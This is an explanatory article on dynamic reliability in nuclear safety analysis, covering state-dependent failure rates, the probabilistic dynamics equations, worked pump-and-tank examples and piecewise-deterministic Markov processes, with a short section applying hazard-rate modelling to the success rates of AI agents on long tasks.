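# Dynamic Reliability and the Theory of Probabilistic Dynamics

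## What does it mean for a failure rate to depend on the state of the system?

Dynamic reliability is the study of systems whose parts fail at rates that depend on physical conditions, and in which each failure changes those conditions. In a typical case, heat shortens the life of a cooling pump in a power station, and when the pump stops, the water gets hotter for every other component nearby. Engineers developed the subject mainly for nuclear reactors, and they call its mathematical core probabilistic dynamics. They usually use it to calculate a single number, such as the probability that the coolant will exceed a temperature limit within the next day.

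Most reliability calculations leave out this loop. An analyst assigns each component one failure rate before the calculation starts, then combines the components by logic. Tolo and Andrews, in *An integrated modelling framework for complex systems safety analysis*, credit that approach with a crucial role in the design and operation of complex systems over several decades. It works well when conditions stay close to normal, but has problems when they move far from normal during the accident the analyst wants to study.

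### Hazard rate and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a failure happens now, given that none has happened yet. Suppose that 1,000 identical pumps start together, that 900 are still running a week later, and that 9 of those fail during the next hour. The hazard rate in that hour is 9/900, or 0.01 per hour. Dividing by the original 1,000 would instead give the share of all the pumps that fail in that hour. For a single component, engineers usually call the hazard rate the failure rate and write it λ.

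The survival function S(t) is the probability that no failure has occurred by time t. It follows from the hazard rate in a few lines. During a short interval Δt, a fraction λ(t)Δt of the units still running fails, so

S(t + Δt) ≈ S(t) × (1 − λ(t)Δt).

Chaining many such intervals together and letting them shrink turns the product into an exponential:

S(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du ).

The integral is the accumulated hazard, and the failure probability is 1 − S(t). The accumulated hazard is not a probability, because it can exceed 1, but when it is small it nearly equals the failure probability. For example, an accumulated hazard of 0.05 gives a failure probability of 0.049. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA's engineers, allows using it as an approximation for the failure probability when it is below 0.1.

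They also call a constant failure rate the standard assumption. The integral then reduces to λt and the failure probability to 1 − exp(−λt). This assumes that the component does not age and that burn-in testing has removed every unit with an early defect. Such a component is memoryless, meaning that if it is still working after a thousand hours, it is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in its first.

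In practice, hazard rates often change over time. Many components follow a bathtub curve, with a high failure rate at first, a long flat stretch, and a rise at the end as parts wear out. Stamatelatos and colleagues plot the hazard during the Space Shuttle's ascent. In their plot, the main engines have a flat rate until the boosters separate, while the solid rocket boosters follow a curve much closer to the bathtub shape.

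A bathtub curve is still only a function of time, so it gives two pumps of the same age the same failure rate even if one stands in cold water and the other in water close to boiling. In dynamic reliability, the failure rate depends on conditions such as water temperature instead of the pump's age.

### The state of a system

Devooght and Smidts (1992), who gave the field its mathematical theory, described the state of a reactor by two sets of variables. The process variables, written x, are continuous physical quantities such as temperature, pressure or level. The configuration, written i, is discrete and specifies which components are running, stopped or failed.

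While the configuration stays the same, x follows a deterministic path, called the flow. For example, with a certain valve open and a certain pump running, the level in the tank rises at a rate determined by the physics. When a component fails or an operator shuts a valve, the configuration jumps, and x continues from the same point along a different path.

The rate of moving from one configuration to another is the transition rate, and it may depend on x. A state-dependent failure rate is no more than that. Brissaud, Smidts and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Cooperating Digital-Based Systems*, give the resulting probability. In its simplest form, if the components are in configuration i at time t, the chance that they leave it before t + τ is

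1 − exp( −∫₀^τ λᵢ(x(t + u)) du ),

where λᵢ is the sum of the rates of every transition out of i. This is the survival formula again, except that one now reads the rate off at each point of the path that x follows.

Their case study is a simplified version of the Europa fast reactor, a benchmark problem for accident analysis. A pump drives liquid sodium through two channels. Sensors measure the sodium's temperature and flow rate, and controllers should trigger an emergency shutdown if the temperature gets too high or the flow too low. If the pump fails, the sodium heats up. But a sensor's failure rate can depend on temperature, as in one of Brissaud and colleagues' examples, so a pump failure can make a shutdown necessary and also make it less likely to happen.

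Devooght and Smidts derived their equations assuming the Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the present state and not on how the system reached it. For a tank at 60 °C with its pump running, it should make no difference whether the water took ten minutes or ten hours to reach that temperature. Whether the property holds depends on the variables chosen to describe the system as much as on the system itself. If time at high temperature permanently damages the pump's seals, then temperature and configuration are not enough to describe the state, and the property fails for the pair (x, i). Adding the damage as another variable can restore it, though the computation must then handle a larger state. Brissaud and colleagues do something similar with "deviation variables", which track changes such as the drift of a sensor or the growth of a crack.

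### What fault trees and event trees leave out

An event tree runs forward in time. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it in *Event tree*, it starts with an initiating event, which is a challenge to the plant's operation, and branches according to whether each responding system succeeds or fails. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence, ending in safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core. The analyst assigns a probability to each branch and multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along the path. If cooling fails once in ten years, the backup pump then fails with probability 0.05, and the emergency supply then fails with probability 0.01, all three fail with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.00005 per year.

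A fault tree works backward from a system failure to its possible causes, and often supplies the branch probabilities for an event tree. Following NRC's *Fault tree*, the analyst identifies the equipment failures and operator errors that would cause the system failure, joins them with AND, OR and "M out of N" connectors, and continues down to components for which failure data exist. Two pumps that can replace each other are joined by an AND because both must fail, while two valves in one pipe are joined by an OR because either can block the flow. If the probabilities are small and independent, the analyst multiplies them at an AND and adds them at an OR.

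This arithmetic leaves out the process variables, so a fault tree can include a pump failure but not the rise in temperature that follows. Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts (2022), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Cyber Security Risk Analysis in Nuclear Reactors*, object that the classical methods cannot let failure rates depend on physical conditions, or let an operator's behaviour change under the stress of a worsening accident. These methods also do not capture how random failures and operator errors change the system's course over time.

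Analysts who use fault trees do consider the environment. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a component's failure rate should fit its operating environment, and they combine an operating rate with a non-operating one according to the share of the mission the component spends running. They also describe dynamic fault trees, which have special gates for failures whose order matters. These are improvements, but the analyst still chooses the rates beforehand, and a failure inside the tree does not change the temperature the analyst assumed when choosing them.

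Izquierdo, Melendez and Devooght (1996) proved that deriving the classical event tree rigorously from probabilistic dynamics requires assuming that all transitions are setpoint transitions. A setpoint is a threshold on the process variables at which a control or protection device has to act, such as the pressure at which a relief valve should open. If the configuration changes only at setpoints, the physics determines when each branching occurs, and the analyst can draw the branches in a fixed order. The assumption does not hold if, for example, a pump may stop at any moment.

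### A pump in a warming tank

An invented example shows roughly how large the error can be. A backup pump must run for five hours while the tank around it warms from 20 to 70 °C at a steady 10 °C an hour. The pump's failure rate is 0.01 per hour at 20 °C and doubles with every 10 °C rise, so after t hours it is 0.01 × 2ᵗ per hour, reaching 0.32 at the end. Three ways of calculating the failure probability give quite different answers.

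| Failure rate in the calculation | Accumulated hazard | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Value at 20 °C throughout (0.01 per hour) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value at the mean temperature, 45 °C (0.057 per hour) | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Rate integrated along the path | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The accumulated hazard in the last row is the integral of 0.01 × 2ᵘ from 0 to 5, which is 0.01 × (2⁵ − 1)/ln 2 = 0.447, so the failure probability is 1 − exp(−0.447) = 0.36. An analyst who used the room-temperature rate from a table would underestimate this probability by a factor of about seven.

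The middle row is the more instructive mistake because it seems to take the heat into account. The mean temperature is correct, but the failure rate curves upward with temperature, so hot hours add much more hazard than cool hours save. Compared with its value at 45 °C, the pump's failure rate is 0.26 per hour higher at 70 °C but only 0.05 per hour lower at 20 °C. For any curve that bends upward like this, the average of the rates is higher than the rate at the average temperature, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Here the average rate along the path is 0.089 per hour, against 0.057 at the mean temperature. Slightly more than half of the accumulated hazard comes from the last hour.

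Temperature histories with the same mean of 45 °C can give almost any answer over a wide range. A tank that stays at 45 °C for five hours gives 0.25, while one that spends two and a half hours at 20 °C and then two and a half at 70 °C gives 0.56.

This example needs no new theory. The tank warms in the same way every time, so the failure rate is a known function of time and the ordinary survival formula applies. The difficulty arises when the temperature's path is itself random. Suppose the tank warms only because the main cooling has failed, and keeps warming at the same pace until a crew restores the cooling after four, five or six hours. The backup pump's chance of failing before then is 0.19, 0.36 or 0.60, respectively. An event tree has a single branch for "backup pump runs until cooling returns", and no single probability on that branch is right for all three cases. Averaging over the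 repair times solves this only if nothing else in the accident affects the temperature. If other failures speed up or slow down the warming, the analyst has to model the temperature and the components jointly.

Whether the pump fails before or after another event can also matter. If an alarm is set at 60 °C, which the tank reaches after four hours, the pump fails before the alarm with probability 0.19, and after the alarm but within the five hours with probability 0.17. In the later case the operators have had a warning and may have a replacement ready. A fault tree that records only the pump's failure does not distinguish the two cases, although their outcomes may be very different. Devooght and Smidts (1996) used the crossing of a safety threshold to illustrate this effect of timing when several sequences of events run in parallel.

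### Where the theory came from

Fault trees came out of American missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s, and reactor analysts combined them with event trees in the 1970s. In the 1980s, reactor safety researchers began to include the physical behaviour that these methods left out; Amendola and Reina, for instance, analysed the Europa reactor in 1984. *Probabilistic dynamics* (1994), a comparison of two of the new methods, traces them to a feeling that classical safety assessment "ill-treated" dynamics. The general theory dates from 1992, when Devooght and Smidts introduced continuous event trees, in which a branch can open at any instant, and equations for the probability of every state over time. Separately, the probabilist Mark Davis had developed a theory of processes that move deterministically between random jumps, and Brissaud and colleagues later recognised that their own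 reactor model was such a process.

Industry has been slow to adopt dynamic reliability methods. In *Dynamic reliability*, Labeau, Smidts and Swaminathan (2000) reviewed the methods, judged them more realistic in principle, and found no serious effort to use them in industrial applications. Ten years later, Brissaud and colleagues reported much the same, which they attributed to the theoretical nature of the work and the lack of a general software platform. Tolo and Andrews also cite the amount of computation required, and note that fault trees and event trees remain the common language of designers, analysts and regulators.

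### Why the same question now comes up for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) defines the agent as the model together with its scaffold, the software that passes text to the model and carries out its actions. A run is one attempt at a task, and each step in it is one action with its result. The context is the text the agent has when it chooses its next action, including earlier actions and their results.

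An agent resembles the tank because both involve feedback. Each step adds to the context and may change the files or websites the agent is working on, and the next action depends on both. A wrong assumption at step 3 may still be in the context at step 30, which would raise the hazard. The agent may also become familiar with the task or catch its own mistakes, which would lower the hazard.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this vocabulary to agents built on language models. It defines the hazard at step t as the probability that an agent makes its first "claim" at that step, given that it has not made one before. A claim ends the episode but is not a task failure in the ordinary sense. With steps in place of hours, the survival function becomes a product, S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ). The hazard varies with the step number, the model family and the experimental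 condition, but has no term for what the agent has written so far, so it is closer to a bathtub curve than to a rate that depends on the state.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord modelled failure at tasks with the simplest possibility, a constant hazard rate per minute of the time a skilled person needs for the task. Under this model, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model fit data from the research organisation METR about as well as METR's own curve did, though Ord ran no formal test, and he remarked that memorylessness would be surprising in an agent that reasons. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate, persuaded by an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the hazard fell for every AI model. Zhao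 disputes the inference because the data come from many different tasks, each at a single length, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can show a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising.

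## Which equation gives the probability of every state over time?

The unknown in probabilistic dynamics is a function π(x, i, t). For a tank whose only process variable is its temperature, π(x, i, t) dx is the probability that at time t the components are in configuration i and the temperature lies between x and x + dx. Adding these probabilities over the relevant configurations and temperatures gives, for example, the probability that at hour eight the pump has stopped and the water is above 60 °C. *Probabilistic Reactor Dynamics —I* (Devooght and Smidts, 1992) derives the equation that π satisfies. In this theory, the causes of configuration changes include component failures, human errors and the actions of control systems.

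They started from the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation, which holds for every Markov process. The probability of going from state A to state C in two hours is the probability of going from A to B in the first hour times the probability of going from B to C in the second, summed over every state B the system might occupy after one hour. The probabilities can be multiplied because, under the Markov property, what happens in the second hour depends only on B and not on how the system got there. If the second period is very short, the rule becomes a differential equation.

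### Balancing a small region

The probability that the system is in configuration i at time t, with a temperature in the narrow band from x to x + Δx, is π(x, i, t)Δx. In this configuration, the temperature changes at the rate fᵢ(x), and we assume it is rising. During a short time Δt, the probability in the band changes for three reasons.

Systems slightly cooler than x warm into the band between x and x + Δx, which adds fᵢ(x)π(x, i, t)Δt to the probability in the band. Systems near the upper edge warm out of it, which removes fᵢ(x + Δx)π(x + Δx, i, t)Δt.

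Each system in the band leaves configuration i with probability λᵢ(x)Δt, where λᵢ is the total transition rate out of i, so the band loses λᵢ(x)π(x, i, t)ΔxΔt.

Other systems at the same temperature enter configuration i from a different configuration j. Each makes this move with probability p(j→i | x)Δt, where p(j→i | x) is the transition rate from j to i at temperature x. The band gains the sum of p(j→i | x)π(x, j, t)ΔxΔt over all j ≠ i.

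Two transitions within one Δt have a probability proportional to Δt², which becomes negligible as Δt shrinks. Dividing everything by ΔxΔt and letting both go to zero gives

∂π(x, i, t)/∂t + ∂[fᵢ(x)π(x, i, t)]/∂x = −λᵢ(x)π(x, i, t) + Σⱼ p(j→i | x)π(x, j, t).

Each configuration has one such equation. With several process variables, the derivative with respect to x becomes a sum of derivatives, one for each variable.

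The time derivative is the rate of change in probability density at a fixed temperature, such as 50 °C. The transport term, ∂(fᵢπ)/∂x, describes probability moving with the flow. The speed fᵢ is inside the derivative because probability becomes denser where the flow slows down. If tanks warm at 10 °C an hour below 50 °C and at 5 °C an hour above it, a steady stream of them is twice as dense just above 50 °C as just below, even if no component fails.

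The loss term, −λᵢπ, and the gain term, Σⱼ p(j→i | x)π(x, j, t), move probability between configurations without changing the temperature. The two terms cancel when summed over all configurations because probability lost by one configuration is gained by others. Transport only moves probability from one temperature to another, so the total probability stays at 1.

*A finite difference method for Piecewise Deterministic Processes with memory* points out that, without randomness, this equation becomes the Liouville equation, which describes a cloud of systems drifting along fixed paths. If the state changes only through jumps, the equation becomes the master equation, which reliability engineers use for components with constant failure and repair rates. The same kind of derivation works for other physical systems. *Rare desynchronization events in power grids* (2022) derives the corresponding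 equation for a grid whose power fluctuates at random, starting from the change over a short time Δt.

A difficulty remains in that π may not be a smooth density. If a tank starts at exactly 20 °C, all of its probability sits at a single point, and the derivative with respect to x does not exist there. Cocozza-Thivent, Eymard and colleagues (2006), in *Characterization of the Marginal Distributions of Markov Processes Used in Dynamic Reliability*, avoid the problem by working with averages. Choose a smooth, bounded function h(x, i) of the state. Its mean over all possible states must change at a rate equal to the mean of

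fᵢ(x) ∂h(x, i)/∂x + Σⱼ p(i→j | x)[h(x, j) − h(x, i)].

If h is the temperature, for example, the sum is zero because a transition leaves the temperature unchanged, so the condition is that the mean temperature rises at the mean warming speed. Cocozza-Thivent and colleagues proved that only one probability distribution meets the condition for every such h. They describe uniqueness as the difficult part of their result.

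Their proof assumes that the transition rates are continuous and bounded, and that the speed of the process variables grows at most in proportion to their size. These assumptions exclude a shutdown that is certain to happen at 70 °C, because no bounded rate can make an event certain at one instant.

### Generations of branches

Devooght and Smidts also gave an integral form of the equation, which follows histories from one transition to the next. It uses the outgoing density

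ψ(x, i, t) = λᵢ(x)π(x, i, t),

which is the rate at which probability leaves configuration i at temperature x and time t.

A system can leave configuration i at time t only if it started there or entered at some earlier time s. Write Kᵢ(x′→x, u) for the probability density that a system which enters configuration i at temperature x′ next leaves it at temperature x, after a time u. Then

ψ(x, i, t) = ψ₀(x, i, t) + Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ ds ∫ dx′ ψ(x′, j, s) × [p(j→i | x′)/λⱼ(x′)] × Kᵢ(x′→x, t − s).

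Inside the integral, ψ(x′, j, s) counts the systems that leave configuration j at time s. The ratio p/λ is the share of them that go to i and not somewhere else. Kᵢ then carries them to their next departure:

Kᵢ(x′→x, u) = exp(−∫₀ᵘ λᵢ(gᵢ(x′, v)) dv) × λᵢ(x) × δ(x − gᵢ(x′, u)).

Here gᵢ(x′, u) is the temperature the flow reaches from x′ after time u. The exponential is the survival function along that path, and λᵢ(x) is the rate of leaving at its end. The delta function δ is zero unless the flow leads from x′ to x in time u, because the path between transitions is deterministic. The term ψ₀ is the same calculation for first transitions only, which leave the initial configuration.

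Since ψ appears on both sides, one can solve the equation by repeated substitution. Putting ψ₀ into the integral gives ψ₁, the density of second transitions; putting ψ₁ into the integral gives ψ₂, the density of third transitions, and so on. The full solution is

ψ = ψ₀ + ψ₁ + ψ₂ + …

This sum is the continuous event tree, in which branches can start at any moment instead of only at the few points an analyst draws in an ordinary event tree. The trunk is the path the system follows if no transition occurs. The function ψ₀ gives the weight of the branches that leave the trunk at each instant, ψ₁ gives the weight of the branches that leave those branches, and each later term adds the next generation.

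Cocozza-Thivent and colleagues write the probability of moving from one state to another as the same kind of sum, over histories with no transitions, one transition, and more. They also bound the tail of the sum by showing that histories with n transitions contribute at most (Λt)ⁿ/n! if no configuration has a total transition rate above Λ. For a plant where Λ is 0.01 per hour, observed for 24 hours, Λt is 0.24, so all histories with five or more transitions together have a probability below 7 in a million. An analyst could therefore stop after four transitions, unless the accident being studied is as rare as that.

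### Two pumps and a shutdown

Two terms are enough to extend the warming tank example. A main pump holds the tank at 20 °C and fails at a constant rate of 0.02 per hour. When it fails, the backup starts but is too small to cool the tank, which warms by 10 °C an hour. An automatic system shuts everything down safely at 70 °C, five hours after the main pump fails. As before, the backup's failure rate is 0.01 per hour at 20 °C and doubles with every 10 °C rise. The backup cannot fail on standby. What is the probability that the main pump fails in the first ten hours and the backup then fails before the shutdown?

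The first transition is the failure of the main pump at time s, with density

ψ₀ = 0.02 exp(−0.02s).

Integrated over ten hours, this gives 1 − exp(−0.2), or 0.181. The second transition is the failure of the backup after a further u hours:

ψ₁ = 0.02 exp(−0.02s) × 0.01 × 2ᵘ × exp(−0.01(2ᵘ − 1)/ln 2).

The ratio p/λ is 1 because the main pump has only one way to fail. Integrating over u from 0 to 5 gives the backup's failure probability along the warming path, 0.361, and integrating over s gives 0.181 again. The answer is 0.181 × 0.361 ≈ 0.065. If the backup's failure rate stayed at its 20 °C value, its failure probability would be 0.049 and the answer would be about 0.009.

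*Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017), which concerns nuclear and hydraulic power systems, gives the avoidance of "conservative static approximations", which tend to overstate the risk, as a reason for the growing interest in dynamic reliability. The constant rate in this example understates the risk. Using the backup's rate at 70 °C, 0.32 per hour, throughout would instead give 0.145, more than twice the correct value. So whether a static calculation is conservative depends on the temperature the analyst chooses.

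The two terms also give the probability of each state at a particular time. This is the situation at hour ten:

| State at hour ten | Probability |
|---|---|
| Main pump running, tank at 20 °C | 0.819 |
| Main pump failed, backup running, tank still warming | 0.077 |
| Tank shut down at 70 °C with the backup running | 0.061 |
| Backup failed before the shutdown | 0.043 |

The last figure is lower than 0.065 because a main pump that fails at hour nine leaves the tank warming until hour fourteen. Of the 0.077 probability that the tank is still warming at hour ten, 0.022 later leads to a backup failure. An analyst who multiplies branch probabilities without tracking time can easily confuse "both pumps have failed by hour ten" with "the main pump fails by hour ten and the backup fails before shutdown."

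Computer methods often replace the continuous tree with one in which branches open only at fixed times. *Probabilistic dynamics* showed in 1994 that DYLAM, an early program of this kind, is a special case of the continuous theory. The paper compared the two methods on a problem with one two-state component and one physical variable that must not cross a threshold, which is simple enough to have an exact answer for checking both. The author cautioned that tests on more complex problems would be needed to decide which method suits which use.

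In the tank example, if the analyst lets the backup fail only once an hour and uses the failure rate at the start of each hour, the answer is 0.048 instead of 0.065. Half-hour intervals give 0.057 and six-minute intervals give 0.064. These answers are too low because the calculations leave out the rise in temperature within each interval.

### The first exit from the safety domain

In most applications, the relevant failure is a process variable crossing a limit. The safety domain is the region of the process variables where the system is considered safe, and the system fails when it first leaves that region. Suppose the limit is 80 °C, the tank reaches 85 °C at hour six, and a crew cools it to 30 °C by hour eight. At hour ten, the tank is counted in the probability that π assigns to the safety domain, although the damage happened four hours earlier.

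The equation for π can handle this if the analyst solves it only inside the domain and lets probability flow out across the limit but not back in. The probability left inside at time t is then the survival function, and the outflow per hour is the density of the failure time. When the failure is a configuration, like the two stopped pumps, the analyst instead removes probability as it enters that configuration.

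This approach is inefficient when the question concerns many possible starting points. The equation for π must be solved again for each initial condition, such as a different starting temperature, and each solution gives the probability of every later state, most of which have nothing to do with failure. Solving the backward equation once gives the probability of a single outcome from every starting point.

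Let R(x, i, t) be the probability that a system starting at temperature x in configuration i stays inside the safety domain for a time t. In the first short interval Δt, either the configuration stays the same and the temperature moves along the flow, or a transition takes the system to another configuration:

R(x, i, t + Δt) = (1 − λᵢ(x)Δt) R(x + fᵢ(x)Δt, i, t) + Σⱼ p(i→j | x)Δt R(x, j, t).

As Δt shrinks, this becomes

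∂R(x, i, t)/∂t = fᵢ(x) ∂R(x, i, t)/∂x − λᵢ(x)R(x, i, t) + Σⱼ p(i→j | x)R(x, j, t),

with R = 1 at time zero inside the domain and R = 0 outside it at all times. The right-hand side is the expression that Cocozza-Thivent and colleagues average, with R in the place of h. The transition rates now run from i to j and not from j to i, because the equation looks ahead from a known start.

Devooght and Smidts obtained the average time to escape from the domain in the same way. If T(x, i) is that average, then inside the domain

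fᵢ(x) ∂T(x, i)/∂x − λᵢ(x)T(x, i) + Σⱼ p(i→j | x)T(x, j) = −1.

The −1 appears because each hour spent inside uses up one hour of the expected time. For a single pump with a failure rate of 0.02 per hour, a steady temperature, and failure defined as the pump stopping, the equation reduces to 0.02T = 1, so T is 50 hours. Devooght and Smidts (1996) later used an equation of this type, which they call the adjoint formulation, to express the outcome of an accident as a function of its starting characteristics. The outcome could be the probability of crossing a safety boundary or the damage caused by crossing it.

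In the two-pump example, the backward equation gives the probability that a running backup will fail before the shutdown, given the current temperature. This probability is 0.36 at 20 °C, 0.33 at 40 °C and 0.21 at 60 °C. It is lowest at 60 °C, even though the backup's failure rate there is sixteen times its rate at 20 °C, because the pump has already run for four hours without failing and only one hour remains until the shutdown.

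### When an ordinary event tree is exact

The integral form also shows that systems with only setpoint transitions, the condition in the proof by Izquierdo and colleagues, do not need this treatment. The proof defines setpoint transitions as those that depend only on algebraic combinations of the instantaneous values of the process variables. The shutdown at 70 °C is one, and an alarm that responds to the difference between two temperatures would be another.

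The condition matters because of the integral over time. Between transitions the process variables follow a fixed path, so if only a setpoint can trigger a transition, the system reaches it at one definite time, and the integral over all possible branching times reduces to a single term. The device responds or fails to respond, each with some probability, and either way the next path starts from a known point and reaches the next setpoint at another definite time. This gives a finite tree, in which the probability of a sequence is the product of its branch probabilities. When a component can fail at random, the next path may start from any of a continuous range of temperatures, and the later probabilities depend on that starting temperature.

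The two-pump calculation gives a product, 0.181 × 0.361, as an event tree would, because the tank is at 20 °C whenever the main pump fails and so always warms along the same path. An analyst could put 0.361 on the backup pump's branch and get the right answer, but finding that number requires integrating the failure rate along the path.

Even this stops working if one more component affects the temperature. Add a ventilation fan that halves the warming to 5 °C an hour while it runs, and suppose that it may stop at any time. The backup's probability of failing before the shutdown then depends on when the fan stops:

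| Fan stops | Backup fails before the shutdown |
|---|---|
| As soon as the main pump fails | 0.36 |
| Four hours later | 0.39 |
| Eight hours later | 0.49 |
| Not before the shutdown | 0.59 |

The fan increases the backup's accumulated hazard by slowing the warming. The shutdown responds to temperature, not time, so slower warming keeps the backup running longer at every temperature on the way up. The accumulated hazard is the integral of λ(x)/f(x) from 20 to 70 °C, so halving f doubles it. An event tree with one branch for "fan runs" and another for "fan fails at the start" would give only the two extreme values. The correct value is an average over the possible times at which the fan stops, which also determine when the shutdown occurs.

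Real protection devices do not quite meet the condition either, since a valve may open some time after the pressure reaches its setpoint, and the delay may vary. Izquierdo and colleagues give approximate formulas for a random delay of this kind, which extend the classical event tree. They also simplify the general equations for certain common situations. Delayed transitions need their own theory, which a later section covers.

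### What the equation costs to solve

Labeau (1998) describes probabilistic dynamics as a fully integrated method that can account for hardware changes, the system's physical evolution and its operating procedures. Each of these adds variables or configurations to the equation, which multiplies the size of the problem. Cocozza-Thivent and colleagues note that the solution usually has no formula outside simple cases, so analysts have to compute it numerically.

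The most direct way is to divide the temperature range into small intervals and advance π in short time steps. *A finite difference method for piecewise deterministic Markov processes* does this with an upwind scheme, which calculates the change in each interval from the neighbour on the side that the flow comes from. The results agreed with a simulation of the same process. The time step must satisfy the Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy condition, which in its usual form means that the flow cannot cross more than one interval per step. For a tank that warms at 10 °C an hour, intervals of 1 °C allow steps of at most six minutes, and intervals of 0.1 °C allow at most 36 seconds. The paper left processes with many dimensions for later work.

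The Europa reactor shows why many dimensions are a problem. The simplified model by Brissaud and colleagues has eight components: a pump, three sensors, three controllers and the emergency shutdown. The pump and the flow sensor have three possible states each. If all eight components had three states, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, configurations. The physical variables include the sodium temperature in each of two channels and the flow rate. A grid with 100 intervals for each of these three variables has a million cells, so with 6,561 configurations the computer would have to store and update about 6.6 billion numbers at every time step. Halving the width of the intervals would multiply the number of cells by eight and double the number of time steps, making the computation sixteen times as large.

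Adding a component with three states triples the size of the problem, but adding a process variable makes the grid, and so the problem, 100 times larger. This is awkward because the usual remedy when the Markov property fails is to add variables, such as the wear on a pump seal or the drift of a sensor.

Following the branches of the tree instead of filling a grid avoids storing cells that the system never visits, but the number of branches grows quickly. With eight components that can each fail in one way, and branching once an hour for a day, there are 16,128 histories with exactly two failures and 774,144 with three. Devooght and Smidts compared DYLAM with a Monte Carlo calculation, which samples histories at random, on a simple benchmark with several components. For the same accuracy, the amount of computation depended much less on the size of the problem with Monte Carlo than with DYLAM.

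## What is a piecewise-deterministic Markov process, and what does it add?

Mark Davis's piecewise-deterministic Markov process moves along a fixed path, jumps to a new state, and follows another fixed path from there. Some jumps happen at random, while others are certain to happen as soon as the path reaches a boundary, such as the shutdown at 70 °C. The equation in the previous section does not cover these certain jumps.

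In earlier models of queues and stocks, the state moves in straight lines between jumps. Davis (1984), in *Lectures on Stochastic Control and Nonlinear Filtering*, extended these models by letting the state follow any smooth curve. According to Arismendi (2021) in *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process (PDMP)*, Davis wanted to give such models a unified theory like the one that already existed for diffusions, which are processes that fluctuate at random at every instant, like the position of a dust grain in water.

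### Three ingredients and a boundary

The state is the pair (x, i) from the previous sections, the process variables and the configuration. Three ingredients determine how it changes:

- The flow gᵢ(x, t) gives the value of the process variables after a time t without a jump.
- The jump rate λᵢ(x) is the hazard rate of a jump in the present state.
- The landing rule Q gives the probability of each state just after a jump, given the state just before it.

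Each configuration also has a permitted range of x, and the flow cannot carry the process past the edge of that range. Write t* for the time that the flow takes to reach the edge, with t* infinite if it never does. The time T of the first jump then satisfies

P(T > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λᵢ(gᵢ(x, u)) du) if t < t*, and P(T > t) = 0 if t ≥ t*.

Before t* this is the ordinary survival function along the flow. At t* it drops to zero, because a process that has not jumped by then must jump. *Optimization of piecewise-deterministic Markov models* (Davis, 1984) describes these forced jumps as happening "surely", unlike the spontaneous ones.

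One can construct a path in four steps:

1. From the starting state, find t* and draw a random time from the survival function without its cut-off.
2. Take the earlier of the two as the time of the jump.
3. Follow the flow until then.
4. Draw the new state from Q and start again.

The warming tank reaches the shutdown after five hours, but its backup pump may fail before then. We can draw a random failure time by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and finding when the pump's survival function falls to that value. If the number is 0.8, the pump fails after 4.04 hours, at about 60 °C. If it is 0.5, the pump would fail after 5.6 hours, so the shutdown comes first. The pump has a 0.64 probability of surviving for five hours, so the first jump happens at exactly five hours with that probability, and the remaining 0.36 is spread over the earlier times.

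A rate that grows without limit can also make an event certain by a given time, though not at a fixed moment. If the pump's failure rate after t hours were 1/(5 − t), its survival function would be 1 − t/5, and the pump would always fail before the shutdown. Davis uses a similar example to distinguish the boundary points that a path can reach from those it never reaches.

The construction has the Markov property, meaning that the past affects the future only through the present state. Suppose an hour has passed since the last jump. The probability of going another hour without a jump is the survival function at two hours divided by its value at one hour, which depends only on the hazard accumulated during the second hour. The present state determines that hazard, because the flow from that state follows the rest of the original path.

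### Probabilistic dynamics as a special case

In the processes that Devooght and Smidts studied, a transition changes only the configuration. Davis's more general landing rule allows a jump to change x, i or both.

To see that the two theories agree otherwise, take a smooth function h(x, i) of the state. Davis showed that, inside the permitted range, its mean changes at a rate equal to the mean of

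fᵢ(x) ∂h(x, i)/∂x + λᵢ(x) [average of h after a jump − h(x, i)].

If a jump does not change x and leads to configuration j with probability p(i→j | x)/λᵢ(x), the rate λᵢ(x) cancels. The result is the expression that Cocozza-Thivent and colleagues averaged to characterise the state probabilities.

The terms of the two theories correspond as follows.

| Probabilistic dynamics | Piecewise-deterministic Markov process |
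|---|---|
| Configuration i | Mode, the discrete part of the state |
| Process variables x | Continuous part of the state |
| Flow | Flow |
| Total transition rate out of i | Jump rate |
| Share of transitions that go to j, with x unchanged | Landing rule for a random jump |
| Setpoint | Boundary of the permitted range |

Davis also requires the value of h just before a forced jump at the boundary to equal its average just after the jump. For example, if h is the probability that a plant gets through the day undamaged, its value at the setpoint must equal the average of its values after each possible response of the control system. The backward equation in the previous section needs the same condition once it includes control actions.

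### Control actions, failures on demand and sudden changes in the process variables

A control system can respond in more than one way when a setpoint is reached, and the landing rule gives the probability of each response. Suppose that at 60 °C a controller signals two cooling valves to open, and that their probabilities of failing to open, called failure on demand, are 0.01 and 0.02. Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2019), in *Application of the interacting particle system method to piecewise deterministic Markov processes*, multiply the probabilities for the components involved. In this example, both valves open with probability 0.9702, only the first fails with probability 0.0098, only the second fails with probability 0.0198, and both fail with probability 0.0002.

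An event tree gives the same four branches, but here each probability may depend on the whole state, including the pressure in the tank when the temperature reaches 60 °C. The multiplication assumes that the valves fail independently once the state is known. If two valves had the same manufacturing defect, they would not fail independently, and an analyst would have to put the joint probabilities into Q directly, which Davis's definition allows.

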